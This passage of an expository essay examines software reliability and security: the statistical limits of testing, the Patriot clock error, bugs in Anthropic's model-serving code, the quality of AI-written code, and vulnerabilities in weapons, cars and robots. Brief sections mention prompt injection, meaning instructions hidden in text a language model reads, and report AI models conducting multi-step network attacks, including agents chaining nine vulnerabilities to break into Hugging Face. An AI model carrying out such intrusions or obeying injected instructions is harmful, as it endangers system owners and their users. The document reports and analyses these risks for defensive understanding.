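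On their first deployment to the Pacific, F-22 fighters had computer failures when they crossed the International Date Line. The crossing was an untested case of this kind, although the developers obviously knew that the line existed. Scharre, relying on a retired general's remarks on CNN in 2007, describes a total computer failure that nearly led to the loss of the aircraft, but accounts of the failure's extent differ.

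### What failure-free testing can prove

Testers who cannot try every case can run the program on a sample of inputs that resemble real use and see how often it fails. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the survival formula for hardware parts applies, and the probability of *N* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*N*). If λ is 3/*N*, this probability is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. After *N* hours without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. After a thousand hours without a failure, for example, they can claim only that the rate is below about three failures per thousand hours.

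Safety-critical systems need far lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil airliners. The requirement formally excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini see no good reason to exempt software when engineers have to quantify every other risk. Supporting such a rate by testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

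The requirement's strictness suits the size of airline fleets. Littlewood and Strigini give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the requirement about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

Butler and Finelli use a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail on average once every 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years, but such systems cost so much that testers can rarely run more than ten.

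Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with a different argument. For an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 10 hours, but only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. Someone with strong prior reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but the test would contribute very little to that confidence.

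These calculations also assume that the test inputs resemble those in real use and that nobody changes the program. Fixing a bug may introduce a new one, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free hours has to restart from zero after each fix.

Developers might instead extrapolate from their progress in removing bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, removing the first six bugs had reduced the chance of failure per input to about 1 in 1,300. If the trend continued, the program would reach their target after programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

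Progress slows because testers tend to first find the faults that cause failures most often. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a military command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose only by a factor of 3.7.

Testing can prove more about systems that rarely have to act, because the number of inputs matters, not the number of hours. If an emergency shutdown system may fail on at most one demand in 10,000, about 30,000 successful tests would support that claim, and a computer might run them in a few days. Ashmore (2014) shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though he thinks measuring it is unlikely to be practical in all such cases. It is hard to measure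 for a flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second.

### Several versions of the same program

Since voting among duplicate computers works well against hardware faults, engineers have tried something similar for software. Several teams write their own versions of a program from the same specification, and the system accepts the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure every 10,000 years.

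However, different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. They conclude from this and other experiments that using several versions improves reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

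Testing cannot easily measure how often the versions fail together. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. An engineer who took the lack of joint failures as proof that the versions fail independently could think the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base never fired at the missile. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error.

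When a Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next from its speed and the time of the last radar detection. It then examined only a limited area around that point, called the range gate.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer had to convert the count before using it. One way to do this is to multiply by 0.1, but 0.1 has no exact binary form. In binary it is 0.000110011…, with the pattern 0011 repeating for ever, much as a third is 0.333… in decimals. The Patriot's registers, which held the numbers used in its arithmetic, had only 24 bits, so the computer had to cut the number short.

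The conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted. This is GAO's figure for the total error after 100 hours divided by the 3.6 million tenths of a second in that time. Cutting the binary form of 0.1 after 23 places produces the same error.

| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
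| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift is the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed. The shifts GAO reports imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second, but its text gives 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. GAO also does not explain why the error mattered when the computer compared two clock times. If the computer had converted both times in the same way, the errors would have almost cancelled.

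Officials at the Patriot Project Office said the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 per cent or more. Data from Israeli batteries showed a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours. The shift grows steadily, so it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not use the data to work out the 20-hour limit. On 21 February it warned Patriot users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock and removed the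 error.

The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. The rounding error would have been tiny under those conditions, so a test that reproduced them would probably have missed it. In the Gulf, American commanders left their data recorders switched off because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis used theirs and found the problem.

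### Bugs in the code around AI models

A mismatch in numerical precision also contributed to a failure at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that worsened Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. All three were in the ordinary software that runs the models, and the models had not changed.

The first bug sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, and this sent far more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. The second bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

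The third bug was the hardest to find. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then choosing among the likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, some steps in this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. As a result, the steps could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround. This exposed another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.

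This second bug appeared only with certain model settings and when the chips handled certain numbers of requests at once. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same question could get a good answer once and a bad answer when asked again.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tried them on small groups of users first. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model's tolerance of errors can therefore hide bugs from testers, much as it can hide corrupted numbers produced by faulty chips. Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation, and the company opened an investigation only late in the month.

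### When AI writes the code

AI systems now write much of the software people rely on. This could change both the number of defects per line and the number of lines.

The evidence on defects per line in AI-written code is fairly reassuring. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* reports 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code, about a quarter fewer than in human-written code. But high-risk alerts were about equally common in both, and in C, AI-written code had more alerts than human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that caused them and found no link between AI assistance and a higher risk of defects.

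Results differ between AI coding agents. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before they merge it into the main program. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days to see which ones programmers later undid. Programmers undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by humans, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often as changes by humans. For three other agents, the difference from humans was not statistically significant.

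AI systems also make different programming mistakes from people. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared almost 800,000 pairs of functions, one written by a person and one by an AI from the same description. The AI versions were about half as long and had simpler logic. The study recommends that reviewers of AI code look for missing input checks, leftover debugging code and insecure default settings. Reviewers who mainly look for overcomplicated code, a common fault in human work, could miss these problems.

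The volume of code is a bigger concern. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

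The company managed this mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent. Given the growth in volume, these figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests had no human review, and roughly four times as many had no written human comment.

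So far, this has not visibly harmed the company's software. The share of changes that developers reverted stayed flat, and they did not rush to fix bugs after merging AI-written code. But developers only revert a change for a problem somebody has noticed, and the company may have applied its AI label to safer changes. He and colleagues see no sudden drop in quality but "cannot rule out quality costs". The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

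Developers can introduce more defects overall, even with fewer per line, if they change enough lines. According to He and colleagues, AI use at the level of April 2026 was associated with about 2.25 times as many changed lines per developer. If alerts measured defects, and AI-written code at this company also had a quarter fewer alerts per line, each developer would introduce about two-thirds more defects than before. This is a rough illustration because it combines data from two different sets of programs.

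Reviewers in other organisations may also be giving each line of code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in public AI research and development projects. As signs of AI use increased, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per 1,000 lines on all kinds of changes, including those with no sign of AI. AI-written changes got a human review less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave less weight to the most prolific contributors.

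AI reviewers could close the gap if they caught the same problems as people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with interviews, found no evidence that using AI reviewers removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume. Problems that reviewers miss can also last. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 22.7 per cent of the issues that AI agents introduced and code-scanning tools detected remained in the latest versions of the programs.

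### What careful development and proof can achieve

Some complex software is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. So many switches were in use that their operators could measure this from experience. The statistical argument allows for software this reliable, but it means that testing cannot confirm the reliability before the software goes into service.

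The space shuttle's software is the usual example of what careful development can do. Scharre reports that NASA reduced the software's errors to zero through a labour-intensive process involving teams of engineers. At the lowest defect rate McConnell gives, 0.1 per 1,000 lines, the shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines would have contained about 50 defects. "Zero" can only mean that nobody knew of any more errors, because a hundred flights without a software failure would show only that the risk of one was below about 3 per cent per flight.

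Scharre considers the process unworkable for systems with millions of lines of code. The F-35's software is 40 times as long as the shuttle's, so the same care would take 40 times the work if effort grew in proportion to length, and more if engineers also had to check the additional interactions.

A development method's good record does not guarantee that the next program will work. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. Someone with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, or about 92 per cent, far from the near-certainty that a flight-control system requires.

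Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that a program meets a precise mathematical specification for every input the specification allows. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem. A strong candidate appeared in 2009, when researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the C code of seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof excludes whole classes of coding errors. But seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of C, and the F-35 has more than 2,000 times as much code.

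A proof also depends on its assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, made no mistakes. Anthropic's third bug was in a compiler, so a proof about the company's own code would not have ruled it out unless the proof also covered compilation.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that the specification may be wrong or incomplete. If the Patriot's specification had required accurate tracking for only a few hours after each restart, the software that failed at Dhahran could have been proved to meet it.

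## How bugs become vulnerabilities

A bug becomes a vulnerability when an outsider can reach the faulty code, trigger the fault at will and gain something by doing so. The Patriot's rounding error helped Iraq, but Iraqi forces could not have triggered it because they had no access to the battery's computer and no way to keep it running past its 20-hour limit.

Suppose the delivery drone's software crashes whenever a parcel's label is longer than 200 characters. No outsider can reach the bug if only the depot's staff write labels, but if customers type their own on a website, any of them can ground a drone. Most have no reason to, but a rival delivery company might. A harmless bug can therefore become a vulnerability years later, without any change to the faulty code, because someone connected the label printer to the internet.

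Testing gives much less reassurance when an attacker can choose when to trigger a fault. A fault that ordinary inputs would trigger only once in 28,000 hours can cause a failure immediately if an attacker knows the right input and sends it. Tests that imitate ordinary use therefore measure reliability, but they are a poor guide to how a program will behave under attack.

An attacker may obtain secret information, alter data, or make the system unavailable when its owner needs it. Even minor flaws can matter, because attackers combine several of them into one serious attack, which engineers call vulnerability chaining. Some attacks need no coding mistake. For example, an attacker can cause bit flips on a shared GPU or hide instructions in text that a language model reads.

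Automation can make a hacked system easier for an attacker to control. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* compares three kinds of aircraft. Hackers might ground a fighter with a pilot on board, but they would struggle to fly it. They could fly a remotely piloted aircraft, but only if they reproduced its controls. With an autonomous aircraft, they would only have to change its high-level orders, and the aircraft would carry them out.

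### Connections, shared parts and suppliers

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter it or take data out. It depends on the system's connections as well as its size. A long program that accepts one kind of input may have a smaller attack surface than a short one that accepts ten.

A weapon with no direct internet connection still takes in information through its radio and radar receivers, and through the USB devices and discs that technicians insert. Some of these entry points are easy to overlook. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that officials in several US weapons programmes thought their systems were safer than others because the systems had no direct internet connection.

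Networks give attackers indirect routes into a system. In 2013 hackers stole the details of 41 million customers of Target, an American retailer. They got into its network through a refrigeration and air-conditioning contractor. The payment system had no direct internet connection, but it shared a network with a system the hackers could reach. Military weapons likewise sometimes share networks with logistics and personnel systems.

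The series rule for hardware applies here too. If 50 systems each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a break-in during a year, the chance of at least one break-in is about 39 per cent. When an intruder in any one system can reach the other 49, every system is exposed to that risk. Dividing the network into separate parts lowers the risk to each system, even if no one fixes any flaws.

Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assured Autonomy* that developers of autonomous systems rely on open-source software and on a long chain of suppliers they cannot control. Their systems inherit the flaws in these components, and combining the components can create new flaws. Several weapons that GAO examined contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which testers looked up on the internet.

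When the maker of a shared component publishes a patch, a correction to the code, attackers also learn from the announcement where the flaw was. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, could have installed a patch for a widely used web application in March 2017. It still had not by mid-May, when attackers used the flaw to expose the data of more than 145 million people.

Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, describes a race that begins when a flaw becomes public. The supplier has to write a patch and the owner has to install it before attackers work out how to use the flaw. Ko cites an average of 39 days for installation alone in 2018, and 340 days for the slowest case. Complexity slows installation. One weapons programme was supposed to install patches within 21 days, but officials told GAO that fully testing a patch could take months because a change to one component could disrupt others.

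### A car and a robot

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it. They could shut off the engine and interfere with the brakes. They entered through an internet-connected component and moved from there to the CAN bus, the network that links a car's control units. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to update their software.

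The Jeep's brakes did not need the internet to work, but attackers could reach them through it because the brakes shared a network with a component that needed an internet connection. Counting the lines of code in the brake controller would not have revealed this danger.

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a vulnerability in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid G1. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi. Anyone within radio range could exploit the flaw to take over the robot, then use that robot to take over others nearby. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

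Neither case involved a criminal attack, so they show that such attacks were possible but not how often they happen. Both flaws were in convenience features, an online entertainment system and an easy set-up process, which the machines didn't need in order to move.

### Whether complexity predicts vulnerability

If complex code is more vulnerable, measurements of code should show where the vulnerabilities are. In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities* (2011), Yonghee Shin and colleagues tested this on the Firefox web browser and a version of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. They measured the size and complexity of each file, how often programmers had changed it, and how many people had worked on it.

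Twenty-four of the 28 measures distinguished vulnerable files from the rest in both programs. Statistical models that combined the measures identified more than 80 per cent of the files with known vulnerabilities and wrongly flagged fewer than 25 per cent of the others.

Most of the warnings from these predictions can be false because vulnerable files are rare. Suppose 300 files out of 10,000 are vulnerable. A model that finds 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 25 per cent of the others will flag 240 vulnerable files and 2,425 that are not, so only 9 per cent of its warnings will be right. Complexity is correlated with vulnerability, but it is a poor predictor of whether a particular file is vulnerable. The correlation may also be inflated, because researchers can count only the vulnerabilities that somebody has found, and people may search harder in complicated files.

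Totals for the whole industry are even harder to interpret. CVE, the main public list of vulnerabilities, had more than 327,000 entries by April 2026, and Ko describes almost exponential growth in the list's early decades. But the amount of software and the number of people looking for flaws in it also grew, so the total cannot show whether a typical program became less secure.

### The defender's sum

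Suppose a system has 100 exploitable flaws, and its owner has a 95 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one. On average, five remain. The chance of finding all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. To have even a 50 per cent chance of finding them all, the owner would need a 99.3 per cent chance of finding each one.

An attacker may need only one flaw that the owner missed. If a system has 100 flaws and the owner finds each with a probability of 95 per cent, equally skilled attackers searching independently have a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.95)¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent, of finding at least one that the owner missed. Attackers who find each flaw only 10 per cent of the time still have a 39 per cent chance. Ten such groups searching independently have a combined chance of 96 per cent.

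The calculation assumes that each side's chance of finding a flaw is independent of whether the other side finds it. In practice, some flaws are harder for everyone to find. In the extreme case, both sides find the same 95 flaws and nobody finds the other five. The owner then cannot find them all, but the remaining five do no harm until someone uses a better search method.

The sum also assumes that one flaw is enough. If an attacker must get through three layers of defence, with an independent 50 per cent chance at each, the attack succeeds only 12.5 per cent of the time. The owner has other advantages, such as access to the source code and the ability to remove a flaw permanently. The sum therefore shows the risk of relying on the search alone, but it does not predict that every system will be breached.

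### Audits of American weapons

GAO reviewed security tests that the US military ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. Nearly all the major programmes had vulnerabilities that could stop a weapon from carrying out its mission. One team of two testers got into a system in an hour and took full control in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third team put a message on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

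Few of the testers' methods were advanced, and some owners had ignored earlier warnings. One programme had fixed only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities found in a previous test, and the testers exploited the same ones again.

Ordinary bugs also helped hide the attacks. One team briefly put a system out of action by rebooting it, but the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed for no apparent reason. On another system, the intrusion detection software picked up the testers, but its warning light was always red, and the operators had stopped paying attention to it. Unreliable software can therefore make a system less secure even when an attacker cannot use any of its bugs directly.

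Some programme officials objected that the testers had more information and access than a real enemy would. Testing organisations and the National Security Agency replied that this made up for the testers' lack of time. One team had 41 hours, whereas an enemy could spend months or years. Test teams also look for the easiest way in and do not try to list every flaw, so GAO concluded that the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total.

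GAO found serious vulnerabilities in complex weapons, but did not show that complexity caused them. It did not compare complex weapons with simple ones, and a default password is a problem in either. The programmes could also have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service.

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), noted in its annual report for fiscal 2018 that military hackers posing as enemies were finding it harder to break into defence networks. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reports that the office did not think defences were improving faster than the abilities of real adversaries.

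In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, 4 not survivable and 2 partly survivable, and blamed the shortfalls mainly on cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, it had judged 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) survivable.

The rise from 30 to 50 per cent may be due to chance. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, six or more of the 12 systems would pass about 12 per cent of the time. The office also assesses different systems each year, and "survivable" covers missiles and jamming as well as hacking. Some networks and subsystems were off limits to its cyber testers, as they had been when GAO investigated.

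The office now has fewer people to do this work. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that staff cuts since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". The Pentagon is also trying to field weapons faster. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight of fast-track programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), but GAO still warned that oversight might not keep up. If fewer vulnerabilities are reported over the next few years, the reason could therefore be either safer weapons or fewer tests.

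### What AI changes on both sides

By 2016, machines could already find and fix some software flaws without human help. That year, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs searched their own software for flaws, corrected it and attacked their rivals.

The organisers of DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws in real open-source software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and produced acceptable patches for 68 per cent of those they found. They also discovered 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

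Nine of the 63 flaws escaped all seven finalists, which also affects the defender's calculation. If each finalist had found half the flaws independently of the others, only one flaw in 128 would have escaped them all, or about half a flaw out of 63. The finalists' actual success rates varied, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that they tended to miss the same flaws.

Ghanem offers an explanation for such shared misses. Let *b* be the probability that a builder introduces a flaw in a given situation, and *t* the probability that a tester misses it. Averaged over all situations, the probability that a flaw gets past both is

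average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive if the tester tends to overlook mistakes in the same situations where the builder makes them. Ghanem argues that this is likely when the AI models that write and check the code have similar training data, even if they come from different companies. One way to measure the effect is to compare how often a tester misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If it misses 50 per cent of the builder's flaws and 20 per cent of the others, 2.5 times as many of the builder's flaws escape as would be expected if the builder's mistakes and the tester's misses were independent.

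Two 2026 preprints that Ghanem cites repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents and found that the agents' programs often failed together. But nobody has yet measured shared failures across building, defending and attacking at once, and Ghanem calls that part of the argument a hypothesis. If it is right, an owner who uses one family of models for everything is most exposed to an attacker who uses something different. Ghanem proposes adding tools that work on other principles, such as formal proofs and conventional code analysers.

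AI can also add vulnerabilities. Ghanem cites a study in which about 40 per cent of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote were exploitable, and another that found at least 62 per cent of some 331,000 AI-written C programs vulnerable. These figures are much worse than the defect counts for AI-written code in real projects. The Copilot study deliberately used tasks in which dangerous mistakes are common, and both studies tested models that developers have since replaced. The results are evidence that AI models can repeat insecure coding practices from their training data, but weaker evidence of how often current models do so.

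In 2026 AI developers began to report large numbers of flaws in software that experts had already searched for years. Anthropic reported in March that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. The model was much worse at turning flaws into attacks, and produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. In April Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that one release of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

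The gap between finding flaws and using them has since narrowed. In April, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, on a network with no active defenders.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face by chaining nine vulnerabilities. The attack relied on every one of them, so fixing any one in time might have stopped it, or at least forced the agents to find another route. The attack also means that system owners can no longer count on minor flaws being too tedious to combine.

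### Whether patching uses up the flaws

Searching for flaws makes software safer only if it reduces the number that attackers can still use. Eric Rescorla questioned whether it does in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). If a program has a great many flaws, removing one barely changes an attacker's chance of finding another, but publishing the flaw tells attackers about it before every owner has installed the patch. Rescorla found no clear evidence that people discovered vulnerabilities in existing programs more slowly over time.

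Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied the vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. Of these, 62 per cent were already present at the start of the period. People reported these old vulnerabilities significantly less often as time went on, as would be expected if fewer were left to find. But the decline was slow, and the old vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

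The two results are compatible. Rescorla studied many programs with imprecise data on when each flaw first appeared, while Ozment and Schechter traced flaws to particular versions of one carefully maintained system. Vulnerabilities may therefore be depleting too slowly to see in most data, or only where developers search hard and add new code cautiously.

The number of unfixed vulnerabilities depends on how fast new code adds them as well as how fast people fix them. Suppose programmers add *a* vulnerabilities a year, and searchers find and fix a fraction *r* of the existing stock each year. The stock then settles at *a*/*r*. With 100 new vulnerabilities a year and a fifth of the stock fixed each year, it settles at 500. If AI doubles both rates, the stock stays at 500. If AI doubles the number added but quadruples the fraction fixed, the stock falls to 250. In both cases, discoveries settle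 at 200 a year, up from 100, so a rise in discoveries doesn't show whether the stock has fallen.

The Firefox figures partly fit this picture. Fixing 22 vulnerabilities did not remove them all, and a stronger model soon helped find 271 more. A falling rate of discovery may therefore mean only that the current searchers have found what they can, which could also explain the slow decline in OpenBSD. Mozilla drew the opposite conclusion from its results, arguing that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. A fair test would be to run equally strong searches on several later versions and see whether they find fewer flaws each time.

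Even if the stock of flaws is falling, owners who don't install patches remain exposed. Firefox normally updates itself, so most of its users benefit soon after somebody finds a flaw. Some of the weapons that GAO studied could receive new software only when they returned to particular locations. For their owners, faster discovery can mean more flaws that attackers know about and nobody has fixed yet.

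## Situations the designers did not consider

A machine can fail in a situation its designers did not plan for, even if it has no broken parts, no coding mistakes and every patch installed. Suppose the delivery drone lands wherever its camera finds a level surface at the customer's address. This works on lawns, driveways and flat roofs, but after heavy rain the level surface may be a flooded garden, and the drone will land in the water. Spare parts would not prevent this, and neither would a formal proof that the program meets its specification, because the specification does not account for flooding.

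### Setting limits on where a machine works

The usual first defence is to define operating conditions and keep the machine within them. Uber did this for the self-driving cars it was testing in Arizona in 2018, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The cars could drive themselves by day or night at up to 45 miles an hour, but only on routes that Uber had mapped, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The software would not start outside the mapped routes, but the person in the driver's seat had to judge the weather.

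A limit is useful only if a person or sensor can detect when the machine has reached it. Designers also cannot set limits on factors they have not thought of. Uber's limits covered roads, speed and weather but not the behaviour of pedestrians.

Surroundings also change after the designers have finished. Topcu and colleagues note that autonomous systems work in places without clear boundaries, which may change abruptly, so a safety argument is valid only for the context its writers had in mind. Manufacturers can keep a machine's design fixed, but they cannot keep a city street from changing. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) reports that aircraft makers stockpile enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production so that the certified design never has to change.

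Sifakis concludes that designers cannot guarantee the essential properties of such systems in advance, and that the systems will have to adapt while in use. But a system that changes after approval is no longer the one the testers examined.

### The grid in ISO 21448

Carmakers have an international standard for this kind of failure, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, because the vehicle's specification is incomplete or its sensors and algorithms are not good enough for the conditions. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electronics and software.

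ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. The same grid for the drone might look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A dry lawn in daylight | A flooded garden, which the engineers have not yet dealt with |
| Unknown | A new kind of paving that nobody tested but the drone handles well | A trampoline that the camera mistakes for a lawn |

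Testing and road experience turn unknown situations into known ones. Engineers can then make a known unsafe situation safe by redesigning the vehicle, or keep the vehicle out of it by narrowing the conditions in which it may operate. They must show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, though they do not have to eliminate every unsafe situation. They can estimate how often each known situation occurs and how much harm it does, but they cannot do this for unknown situations because they have no list of them.

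### Estimating what nobody has seen

It is still possible to estimate how often unknown situations will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German codes during the Second World War. If a fleet of cars has logged *N* events, and *n*₁ types of event appear in the log exactly once, the probability that the next event is of a new type is about

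*n*₁/*N*

With 10,000 events and 40 types seen exactly once, the probability is 0.4 per cent.

This works because an event whose type occurs only once in the log would have surprised somebody who had seen only the other 9,999. Of the 10,000 events, 40 are like this, so if the future resembles the past, the next event has about a 0.4% chance of being a surprise.

Most surprises may be harmless. If 40 of a fleet's 10,000 daily events are of a new type, and its cars mishandle one new type in 20, about two of those 40 will be dangerous. The Good-Turing estimate covers the whole bottom row of the grid, so engineers need other evidence to tell the safe events in that row from the unsafe ones.

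The estimate can take a very long time to fall. Suppose 1,000 types of event each occur once in a million events, so together they make up 0.1 per cent of all events. After 10,000 events the fleet will have met about ten of these types, and the chance that the next event is one of the remaining types is still 0.099 per cent. That chance falls to about 0.09 per cent after 100,000 events and 0.037 per cent after a million. If a single type accounted for the whole 0.1 per cent, the fleet would probably have met it within a few thousand events, and engineers could have dealt with it in one redesign. Statisticians call a large collection of rare types a long tail.

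The method also assumes that the world does not change and that no adversary chooses the events. Engineers can learn little about snow in Boston from a log recorded in Phoenix. The result also depends on how engineers define a type. If they record every object on the road as "debris", they will see few new types, but if they record mattresses, ladders and sofas separately, they will see many more.

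### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was on a mapped route, the road was dry and lit, and the automated system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The crash therefore happened within the operating conditions Uber had set for the system.

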